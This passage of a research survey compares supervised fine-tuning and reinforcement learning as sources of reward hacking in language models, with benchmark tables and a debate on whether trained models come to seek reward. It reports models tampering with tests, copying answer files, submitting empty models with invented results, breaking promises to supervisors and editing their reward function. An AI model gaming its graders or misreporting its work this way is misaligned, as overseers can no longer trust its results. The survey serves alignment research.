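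The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each solution. This reasoning mentioned a test case in half of the 146 training examples, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. SFT makes every token of an example more likely, so it reinforced thinking about the tests along with the honest answer. A reader objected that the language model used to filter the data might have missed some hacks. The researchers had found two or three such cases and removed them by hand. They had not tried training on the answers alone, which would show more clearly whether the reasoning is responsible.

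Training on text that contains no demonstrations of reward hacking can also change how often a model hacks. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, continued the pretraining of Anthropic models on synthetic documents that only discussed reward hacking. One set described Claude as prone to it, and the other described Claude as never doing it. The hacking rate of their largest model rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. Attempts to overwrite a test function were much rarer, at 0.09% after the first set and 0.02% without any documents.

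Further training in realistic conditions removed most of the serious effects, but those that remained tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Hu, Wright and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples, which still reflect the documents, while supervised training uses samples from elsewhere. In another experiment, supervised training appeared to suppress the effect, but the effect returned when the researchers trained the models in a toy environment that rewarded hacking.

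So fixed examples can teach a model shortcuts, cheating and even an interest in cheating, but in each case the fault comes from the data or from how the model generalises. Supervised training has no step that finds an unusual response with a high score and then makes the model produce more of it.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own accepted outputs

That changes when the dataset consists of the model's own successes. In *filtered self-training*, designers sample responses from the model, discard those that a grader rejects, and run SFT on the rest. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) places several well-known methods in this family, including STaR and ReST, and writes their objective as

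J_SFT(π) = Σ μ(y) R(y) log π(y)

where μ is the distribution that produced the samples and the sum covers only responses with positive reward. Apart from a constant factor, this is the negative of the cross-entropy loss for a target proportional to μ(y)R(y). The objective is bounded above, which makes training stable. A response with negative reward would remove the bound, because log π(y) falls without limit as its probability approaches zero, and multiplying by a negative reward turns that into an unlimited gain.

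Filtered self-training therefore has the known kind of optimum that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks, but it can learn a loophole faster. Suppose designers sample the three-response coding agent 10,000 times and keep the responses that pass all ten tests. The agent can't produce a complete repair, so they keep about ten responses, all of which tamper with the tests. SFT then quickly raises the probability of tampering, because its updates are strongest for responses that the agent rarely gives. A single round could produce an agent that always tampers, whereas the plain policy gradient with partial credit needed about 290,000 steps.

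This happens more slowly if the designers keep the honest solutions and weight every response by its reward. The target after one round is 98.8% honest work and 1.2% tampering. Each further round multiplies the ratio of tampering to honest work by 1.0/0.8, or 1.25, so tampering passes 50% after 21 rounds if the model fits each round's target exactly. If honest repairs and tampering both earned 1, the ratio between them would never change, whereas under the policy gradient the more common response would displace the rarer one.

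*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows how close this method is to reinforcement learning. For a pass/fail reward, the expected reward of a policy π equals the average, over samples from the reference policy, of π(y)/π_ref(y) for accepted responses and 0 for the others. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u,

J(π) ≥ E_ref[ R(y) (1 + log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )) ]

Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the SFT objective on accepted responses, so SFT on filtered data raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound equals the expected reward at the reference policy and loosens as the policy moves away. For example, if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, a policy that gives all its probability to the accepted responses, in their original proportions, has an expected reward of 1 but a bound of 0.33.

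A grader's mistakes enter this bound exactly as they enter the expected reward, because R appears in both. The supervised form of the update does not protect against them. Ordinary SFT was hard to game because its targets came from somewhere other than the model and the grader.

### A preference loss with no finite optimum

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also looks supervised. It takes a fixed set of response pairs, in which people preferred y_w to y_l, and trains the policy without a separate reward model. Its loss on a pair is

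L = −log σ(βh), with h = log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) )

h measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses. If people always prefer y_w, no finite h minimizes the loss, as with a reward model. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that the policy then overfits however strong the KL penalty is. A larger β only makes the loss fall faster as h grows. With β = 0.1, reducing the loss to 0.01 takes h = 46, which multiplies the odds by about 10²⁰.

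When people disagree, the best h is finite. If 70% of them prefer y_w, the best h is about 8.5 for the same β. But datasets often contain only one judgment per pair, so every preference looks unanimous, just as a prompt that occurs only once seems to have only one possible answer.

A low DPO loss also doesn't mean that the preferred response has become likely. Both responses can become less likely, as long as the rejected response, y_l, does so much faster, and the probability they lose goes to responses that nobody compared. DPO therefore allows a loophole that ordinary SFT doesn't, because SFT specifies which response should gain probability.

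Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the loss with a squared error,

( h − 1/(2τ) )²

where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. With τ = 0.1 the target is h = 5, or a 148-fold change in the odds, and going beyond it raises the loss again. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO lost a source of regularisation when it dropped the separate reward model, and that the squared loss stops the log-ratios from drifting too far. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats IPO as a KL-regularised problem, which is convex in the policy's probabilities for a fixed set of responses. The data can be the same for both methods, so fixed data alone don't determine whether a training objective has a reachable optimum.

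### Rewards without fresh samples

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded episodes and their rewards, without collecting new ones. Some researchers cite it as evidence that online sampling, rather than reward, causes most reward hacking. They argue that learning from fresh samples is unstable, and that alignment researchers should have paid more attention to this instability than to the supposed agency of reinforcement learners.

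The main evidence comes from *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, in which Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, mostly on simulated robots. They often replaced the true reward with zero, random values, or its negative. On many datasets the agents still performed well. A one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward as fast as possible sometimes did so even when every step forward lowered its reward. It could also stay upright longer than a policy that copied the data.

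One reason for this is that many offline algorithms are *pessimistic*, meaning they give a low value to actions that lead to situations missing from the data. The other is that the recordings of the hopping robot stopped whenever it fell, so the long episodes were mostly the good ones. A pessimistic agent tries to stay within the recorded situations for as long as possible, and for this robot that means not falling over. Li, Misra and colleagues prove that enough pessimism, combined with data that favour good behaviour in this way, gives a near-optimal policy for a class of wrong rewards.

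The protection disappeared when the data lacked that bias. Every recording of halfcheetah, another robot, lasted 1,000 steps however well it ran, and agents with wrong rewards did no better in most cases than the recorded behaviour. In one dataset that mixed good and bad running, performance fell as the reward became more misleading. Datasets from several policies also caused problems, because they too offered many ways of staying within the data. The researchers also warn that if the data favour the wrong behaviour, even a correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

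These results support only part of the claim about online sampling. A fixed dataset keeps out loopholes it doesn't contain. But if the coding agent's dataset included examples of tampering recorded with a reward of 1.0, an offline method could learn to tamper without sampling anything. Filtered self-training also shows that a supervised update can spread a loophole once a grader has accepted it.

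Exposure accounts for both cases because it falls to zero if either the production rate or the acceptance rate does. Offline training can reduce the production rate to zero, and a perfect grader would do the same for the acceptance rate. Ordinary SFT has no grader, so its acceptance rate is zero, and careful selection of the examples greatly reduces the production rate.

However, removing the first factor by confining a policy to its data also keeps it from discovering much that its designers don't already have. Such discoveries are a large part of the reason for using reinforcement learning. A confined policy can still improve on its data to some extent, as the hopping robot did when it outperformed the policies that had produced its data, although it still moved by hopping.

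### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero on the same tasks

The most quoted direct comparison comes from Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 a command line and a set of office-like programming jobs. The tasks fall into four families of six steps each:

- cleaning event data and training a simple model on them
- tracing a fault through service logs
- making a program faster
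- rebuilding a dataset from damaged pieces

The prompt did not mention cheating or monitoring. A program checked the results on hidden data and separately searched the logs for exploits, such as reading the grader's files, changing the tests or skipping required steps.

The tasks had honest solutions but also allowed shortcuts. In one log-analysis task, the honest solution took about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found a file with the precomputed answer and copied it in two calls. In a machine-learning task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the submission checker, found that it never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented results.

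DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training focused on SFT, exploited the set-up in 0.6% of runs. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the same pretrained base model, did so in 13.9%. The difference of 13.3 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 8.9 to 17.4. Each model worked on ten instances per family and 35 chains of linked tasks. The reported intervals are consistent with about 275 scored observations per model, which would mean roughly two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. That is enough to establish a large difference, but V3's rates for the separate families, between 0.4% and 0.8%, are less reliable, because even one exploit in the 60 to 70 observations expected per family would give a higher rate.

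Exploitation rose for all 13 models on harder versions of the tasks, which had more data, tighter limits and more decoys but offered the same exploits:

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
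| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. On the hard tasks, V3's rate was more than six times as high and R1-Zero's was 60% higher, so part of V3's good behaviour seems to depend on honest work being easy. In chains of tasks, the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent couldn't check.

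Thaman finds that, at every vendor, the models that relied most on reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited loopholes more than the vendor's other models did. Among OpenAI's five models, exploitation rose steadily from GPT-4o to o3. The comparison between Anthropic's two models is the least convincing, because Thaman treats the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the one that leans more on reasoning, and outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning either model received. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* points out that the training recipes of frontier models in general are secret, so outsiders can't isolate the effect of optimising a reward.

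Thaman acknowledges a different weakness in the DeepSeek comparison. V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but their whole post-training differs. R1-Zero had reinforcement learning but not the SFT that taught V3 to behave like an assistant, and the missing demonstrations could explain part of the gap. General ability probably explains less of it, since the two models completed similar shares of the tasks (77.8% for V3 and 81.2% for R1-Zero).

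Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no exploits in 275 observations, which shows that low exploitation is possible in a model whose developers also used reinforcement learning. Its true rate could still be as high as 1.3%. Changes to the environment, such as moving the grader's files out of reach and checking each step, cut the average exploitation rate across all models from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss in completed tasks.

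### The same models before and after reinforcement learning

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They tested four pairs of open models where developers had trained the second from the first with reinforcement learning, sometimes alongside other methods. The eight settings included a data-entry job with one empty task file, a sales job with a quota that honest records couldn't meet, and programming problems with one wrong test. The rate of exploitation rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, it roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others.

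The OLMo pair showed the smallest rise and is the most informative. Its first model had already gone through SFT on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so both models could reason at length. In the other pairs, the earlier models sometimes exploited nothing because they couldn't get far enough into the task. The OLMo result suggests that some of the increase in those pairs came from learning to reason rather than from the reward itself. But QwQ and R1 were trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT on their reasoning may have passed on some of their behavior. The second OLMo model also received DPO, so even this pair is an imperfect test.

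Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the exploitation came from exploits that earned rewards during training and how much from the style of reasoning that such training encourages. *It's Just a Small Weapon* bears on that question by changing the training tasks and keeping the method. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the researchers had made easy to hack with the same training on ordinary ones. Before this, one model had learned a character from assigned rules and the other from rules grounded in values. Hacking rates on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, where the tests conflict with the task, were then:

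| Model | After ordinary coding tasks | After hackable coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% |
| Value-grounded rules | 6.4% | 13% |

On Impossible-SWEbench, a second benchmark of this kind, both models hacked less after ordinary training than before it. Their rate of lying on a test of honesty did rise, from about 18% to 25% in one model and to 23% in the other. The large increases in coding exploits occurred only with tasks that rewarded them.

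### How much of a rising reward is hacking

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The Qwen3-VL models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model judged whether each response was a hack, such as a needless refusal, and scored responses from before and after reinforcement learning from 0 to 10.

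The simplest reward considered only whether the model refused. Refusing earned 3 on a risky question and −1.5 on a harmless one, and answering earned the reverse. A model that always recognised the risk would score highest by behaving correctly. One that is unsure, and thinks a question risky with probability p, does better by refusing whenever

3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p)

which holds for p above 1/3. In the training set, 36% of the questions were risky, so even a model that ignored the images would gain by refusing everything. A penalty for length made short refusals more attractive still. If an answer is 90 words longer than a refusal, the threshold falls to 23%.

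With this reward, the two-billion-parameter model's training score rose while the judged quality of its responses fell by 0.98 points relative to the SFT model. The judge classed 42.6% of its responses as hacks. A second reward also compared the words of the response with a reference answer:

| Model size | Hacks, refusal-only reward | Hacks, reward with reference answer | Responses worse than the SFT model's, reward with reference answer |
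|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% |

The better reward raised average quality at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but many individual responses became worse. With the refusal-only reward, even the largest model gave a worse response than its SFT version 54.9% of the time.

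In a test on charts, a reward that depended only on the format of the answer rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its own. Per unit of extra reward, accuracy improved less than a quarter as much as it did with rewards that checked the answer.

Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new failures as well as inheriting old ones. Their evidence is that hacks were more common among responses that the training reward scored above the SFT model's. This shows that the reward favoured hacks, but the SFT model might have hacked on some of the same questions, and they report no hacking rate for it. The fall in judged quality is better evidence because it comes from a direct comparison of the two models. However, only 12% of the questions in the SFT data were risky, compared with 36% in reinforcement learning, so some of the extra refusals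 may be due to the larger share of risky questions.

### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

None of these studies trains the same starting model on the same tasks with both methods and then counts exploits. A clean comparison would keep the initial weights, prompts, amount of reasoning and opportunities to cheat the same. It would also have to control the demonstrations, because if the SFT examples contain no cheating and the reinforcement learning environment has a loophole, the data differ as well as the method. Researchers could vary the share of SFT examples that show cheating and compare it with how often the initial policy passes by cheating.

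They would also need to decide when to stop training. If both models were trained with the same amount of computing power, one might be much more capable and so better at finding exploits. Comparing the models at equal success on the intended task would avoid this problem. Testing them on both easy and hard tasks would show whether good behaviour survives when honest work becomes harder.

Whether reinforcement learning looks harmful or harmless in a comparison can also depend on the training that came before it. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning after SFT on a narrow dataset improved an agent's results on its training tasks but worsened them on other tasks, largely because the agent learned to stop early. With a more diverse SFT dataset and the same reinforcement learning, results on the other tasks improved.

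Two further groups would help identify the cause. One would use filtered self-training with the same grader as reinforcement learning. If its models exploited the grader as often as those trained with reinforcement learning, the cause would be the grader's errors rather than the policy gradient. The other would use reinforcement learning with the loophole closed, to measure how much exploitation comes from reasoning practice alone. Each group would need several runs, since Deng and colleagues found that the onset of hacking varied considerably between runs with identical settings.

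## What an unreached optimum implies about risk

Researchers were arguing about what to infer from best-scoring behaviour before most of the experiments on loopholes took place. Much of the argument happened in online essays and their comments, and it involves several similar claims that are easy to confuse. These include the claims that training selected a policy for earning high reward, that the policy earns the highest reward possible, and that it chooses its actions in order to get reward. The first can be true when the other two are false.

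### From earning reward to seeking it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward signal. Once intelligent enough, such a system would take control of the signal, which researchers call *wireheading*. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) denies that policy-gradient training generally creates such a system. Turner had earlier helped prove the power-seeking result that Skalse and colleagues cite. He has since written that thinking of trained agents as reward maximisers led him to misdirect thousands of hours into such theorems.

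Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He describes an agent whose trainer rewards it by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations behind that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the agent later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would start pressing the button itself, since training has never strengthened a decision made to get the button pressed. It might avoid the button, because pressing it would train the agent to care about the button and to leave the rubbish on the floor.

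Turner answers the objection that training selects for reward by arguing that it selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal that is also the only red object around, training favours seeking the goal or seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about it.

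The argument assumes that an agent learns only from experiences it has. Control runs by Lyu and colleagues support this assumption, since the policy did not learn exploits that it almost never sampled. The runs measured only behaviour, so they don't support the conclusion about motives. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which has already learned what rewards and graders are.

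### The raspberry and the blueberry

Turner later gave an example in which an agent's own choices keep it from the optimum. The agent has always received a reward of 1 for getting a raspberry, and it now faces a maze containing a blueberry that carries a reward of 100. It understands that getting the blueberry would train it to go after blueberries, which would mean fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. The update that would have changed its preference never happens.

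Some algorithms would prevent this. Value iteration, for example, calculates each position's value from the positions that can follow it, which policy-gradient training does not do. If the maze takes 50 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, value iteration gives the blueberry a value of about 61 at the entrance, so the agent has to go in.

The softmax rule shows how thoroughly the agent must avoid the maze. Treat the decision as a single choice between two logits, and let π be the probability of entering. With exact gradients, the log-odds of entering rise at the rate

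198 π(1 − π)

An agent that enters once in a million attempts would come to prefer the blueberry after about 5,000 steps of size 1, and one that enters once in a billion attempts would take about five million steps. A softmax policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so the agent can only delay the change, though possibly for longer than training lasts. Turner accepts that an agent forced to try wireheading would become a wireheader.

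One commenter objected that an agent that can predict how a reward will change it can surely predict the reward too, so a planning agent would take the blueberry. His example was EfficientZero, which plans using a learned model of its environment. Another commenter replied that such an agent still acts on learned estimates of value, which can differ from the reward. The first commenter answered that EfficientZero keeps correcting its estimates as it plans. He argued that every better plan it discovers is a kind of blueberry, so an agent that avoided blueberries would never improve.

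The objection is convincing for a system built to plan for predicted reward, but Turner's essay is about policy-gradient methods, which don't build in that kind of planning. With these methods, the example depends on an agent that understands its own training well enough to resist it but still cares about something other than reward, which is an unusual combination.

### Christiano's case for following the score

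The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Turner that gradient descent won't find optimal policies, but he did not think this changed much. He argued that if one policy scores higher than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to produce it, even if there are exceptions. A system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score higher by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so he expects training to favour such reasoning over time.

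He also doubted that exploration was the obstacle. Rewards are imperfect even on ordinary tasks, so an agent can find a gap between reward and task without exploring anything unusual. Suppose an answer key is wrong for 3% of problems. In a batch of 256 rollouts on different problems, the correct answer would be marked wrong on about eight. A policy that solved every problem would score 0.97, while one that predicted the key's answers would score 1.0.

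This shows that the gap is common, but it affects training only if the policy sometimes gives the answer that the grader rewards. Jose and Stastny's reward favoured hacking in every run, but in some of the runs without preparatory documents about hacking, the policy never learned to hack.

Christiano's expectation is better supported once the policy samples both behaviours. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, for example, the policy adopted a second exploit that was more widely accepted.

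Turner replied that a higher score explains why training *should* produce a policy, but not how it does. Christiano had asked why, on Turner's view, GPT-3 ever learned to think about the meanings of words instead of only their statistical associations. Turner answered that the supervised case differs because it provides exact gradients towards the desired output. The coding agent fits this answer, since a supervised example of tampering would make tampering much more likely, while the policy gradient barely changes its probability.

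That contrast is large only for rare behaviour. If the policy already tampers half the time, the supervised rate is 0.5 and the policy-gradient rate is half the advantage. Turner's account therefore describes the start of training better, while Christiano's describes what happens once a behaviour is common enough to be reinforced quickly.

### Kosoy on missing the target

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, accepts that deep learning often stops short of the best reward, but she doesn't find this reassuring. She argues that if an AI would be unsafe even when training worked as intended, errors in training are very unlikely to make it both safe and highly capable. She compares hoping that they will to expecting a rocket to reach the Moon because of errors in the equations of its orbit.

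Another researcher replied that two errors can sometimes cancel. Suppose that one long sequence of actions lets an AI hack its own memory and receive the maximum reward. Random exploration will almost certainly never find this sequence, and the AI may avoid it for the same reason many people avoid addictive drugs. The reward function wrongly scores the sequence highly, but the AI never learns to want it. He claimed only that such arguments should be considered case by case, not that they would solve alignment as a whole.

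Kosoy answered that the AI would then fail in some other way that could be just as bad. A rocket with faulty navigation that misses the Moon doesn't land on Mars as a result. She also argued that if the training data fit both the intended goal and a flawed one, learning would tend to favour the simpler goal. A rule such as "the reward is these bits of the input" is simpler than human preferences.

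The rocket analogy leaves out the initial policy. A rocket that misses could end up anywhere, but a language model whose training stalls stays near its starting point or settles on a common response that scores fairly well, which for the coding agent was honest work. Gao and colleagues also found that the true score peaked well before the proxy score did, so stopping early was better than continuing.

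In both cases, though, the good result depended on something other than missing the optimum. The agent already knew how to work honestly, and the proxy agreed with the true reward for part of the way. With the refusal-only reward of Yao and colleagues, a policy could just as well have settled on needless refusals. Kosoy is right that falling short of the optimum doesn't itself produce good behaviour, but it can preserve good behaviour learned in earlier training. These examples don't test whether it still does so as a system becomes much more capable.

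### How much room the reward leaves

The forum author porby thinks the label "reinforcement learning" matters less than how much freedom training leaves the model. He imagines a two-legged robot that must climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. One reward is zero until the robot reaches the top. The other gives feedback on every step, down to small errors in the position of a toe.

The second reward makes training easier and also narrows down how the robot will walk. Training on the first would almost certainly fail, because the robot would never reach the top and so never get a useful gradient. Even if training did succeed, porby sees little reason to expect a normal walk. The robot might exploit the physics simulation to launch itself across the map. A sparse reward makes training less likely to work and the resulting behavior harder to predict.

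On this view, reinforcement learning works only with guidance, such as frequent rewards, a restricted environment or a good model of the world. Pretraining gives language models much of that guidance. It makes correct solutions common enough for a pass/fail reward to reinforce, and makes familiar kinds of solution more likely than strange ones. It also teaches models about test software, so a familiar solution may itself be an exploit.

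Dense rewards narrow the set of policies an agent is likely to learn, which makes training safer only if the rewards match the intended behaviour. The step rewards given to Verma's web agents did not, and the agents learned to fill in forms forever.

Porby's critics asked him about searches that are neither blind nor tightly guided. MuZero, a program that plays board games by planning with a learned model, has enough structure to train well, yet nobody can predict its chess strategies by reading its code. Porby agreed that such systems exist and that better versions in open-ended environments would be more worrying. He maintained that MuZero is still far from an unrestricted search, so people can rule out some outcomes without knowing its moves. For example, they can be confident that chess training won't give it plans for anything outside chess.

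A model trained with supervision can also inherit a solution that was found with little guidance. Another commenter asked why a model that imitates a policy trained by reinforcement learning would be any safer than the original. The same question applies to models fine-tuned on DeepSeek R1's reasoning.

### Policies that learn to plan for reward

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that a simple training algorithm can produce a policy more sophisticated than itself. Policy-gradient training does not plan, but it may produce a policy that does. His example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives more reward.

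A small network that receives no input learns during training to pull the left of two levers because that lever has given reward. If someone then stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left. This fits Turner's account, since the network has learned an action that used to earn reward and has no way of pursuing reward itself.

If a network with memory is trained in the same way, but sees the rewards from its earlier pulls and has the levers swapped from time to time, it can learn to switch levers after several failures. It can keep doing this after its weights stop changing. For example, if the better lever pays 75% of the time, the worse one pays 25% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that a swap has just happened, each failure triples the odds of a swap. Five failures in a row raise those odds from 1:99 to about 2.5:1, so switching becomes the better choice. A network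 that behaves this way is in effect estimating which lever will pay and acting on the estimate.

This refutes any claim that policy-gradient training can never produce a policy that pursues reward, but it does not show that such policies are typical. Gwern says the outcome depends on the environment, the data and the computing power. He also thinks ordinary text prediction can produce agents, because a large enough model learns to imitate the people who wrote the text. If so, training without policy gradients could still produce a model that plans.

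Turner and Gwern disagree even about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches through possible moves. Gwern considers it a reward optimiser because a long enough search finds the moves that win, whatever mistakes its network makes about individual positions. Turner points out that much of AlphaZero's skill comes from the network's learned judgments, and that it plays very well even without the search. He would call a system reward-driven only if most of its performance came from searching directly for reward. They agree on how the program works, so this part of the dispute is largely about what counts as pursuing reward.

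### Exploiting a grader and valuing reward

When language models began to exploit their tests, some readers took this as evidence against Turner's essay. In a later essay, he replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. A model that hard-codes a test's expected outputs has found an unintended solution. A model that values reward itself would try to increase it for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function. Turner says researchers have observed almost entirely the first kind. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards editing its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

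The experiments on loopholes provide little evidence for or against Turner's claim. A policy that tampers with tests out of habit and one that tampers because it wants reward would produce the same rollouts and receive the same updates. Exposure predicts which exploit training will find, but not the policy's motive for using it. Even a model's written reasoning is ambiguous, since the model may use "reward" to mean only doing well.

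The distinction is also sometimes hard to apply. One commenter mentioned a model that was told to make a program fast and overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. This looks like reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, and like an unintended solution if the timer only supplies an input to that function.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether beliefs about reward affect a model's behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although the task required it. The models were checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for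 OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader would reward. Later checkpoints also followed the grader more often on coding style, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between tests. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises, so they also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general.

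The late checkpoint's behavior fits poorly with the view that training strengthens only task-related habits. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time and left the task undone, although it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task completed. That resembles the choice in Turner's 2022 definition, which is to take reward without completing the task. His later prediction sets a stricter test, requiring a model to make that choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, after standard training, and to try to influence the reward signal itself. Doing what a grader rewards doesn't meet the last condition.

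Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Both would follow the grader while it has power over them, but the second might stop once the grader loses that power.

Exploiting graders and seeking reward can nevertheless go together. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), by the same researchers, notes that neither implies the other. A model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, and a model that seeks reward may behave well because it expects good behaviour to be rewarded. But in the paper's tests of a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack, the grader's influence on one choice of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. A second model trained to hack, based on Kimi K2.5, changed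 much less.

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that reward could not become a system's main goal because the system would not know about reward early in training. He has withdrawn that argument because language models learn about reward in pretraining. He also thinks these models may absorb a stereotype of smart AIs as reward seekers. But he still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser unless someone sets out to make one.

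### When reasoning replaces exploration

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how a capable model finds high-scoring behaviour. If it can find exploits only by chance, it is very unlikely to find a long one. An exploit that takes 20 commands, each of which the model has a 10% chance of trying, has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. But if in 1% of rollouts the model reasons about how its work will be graded, and this leads to a working exploit half the time, the probability is 0.5%, or about 1.3 exploits in a batch of 256.

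This kind of reasoning also transfers between tasks, whereas a particular exploit may work only once. *Demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking* argues that pretrained models can already reason about what a task is testing, and that reinforcement learning amplifies this reasoning because it happens to produce high-scoring answers. The model doesn't need to start with a bad goal. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives some evidence of this amplification, since a model relied increasingly on hints about reward rather than direct instructions during capabilities training.

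Such discoveries don't require training, as Roth and colleagues' Wordle games showed. This supports Christiano and Gwern's view, because a model can reason its way to something it would never sample by chance. Turner's premise still holds in a weaker form, since reinforcement learning can strengthen such reasoning only if the model does some of it.

### Equal training or equal usefulness

People who ask whether reinforcement learning is riskier than imitation may be comparing different things. One participant in the discussion with porby argued that a developer who avoids reinforcement learning might need a much smarter model to get the same useful work done. If much of the danger comes from how smart the model is, that smarter model could be more dangerous. Useful agents also need some of what reinforcement learning teaches, such as acting competently over many steps, so any other method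 would have to teach it too.

He therefore suggested avoiding some kinds of reinforcement learning, especially those that add much risk and little usefulness. Two of his concerns were strategies that people cannot understand and outcome-based training that rewards clever exploitation of the grader. Another researcher expected imitation to remain the most efficient source of new abilities until models come very close to human level, which would leave less for reinforcement learning to do. A third pointed out that AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, needed a massive amount of reinforcement learning to get near the level of the best human players.

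Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero doesn't settle the argument about substitutes, because the two models share a pretrained base. A test of that argument would compare a model trained by reinforcement learning with a larger imitator that does the same work equally well.
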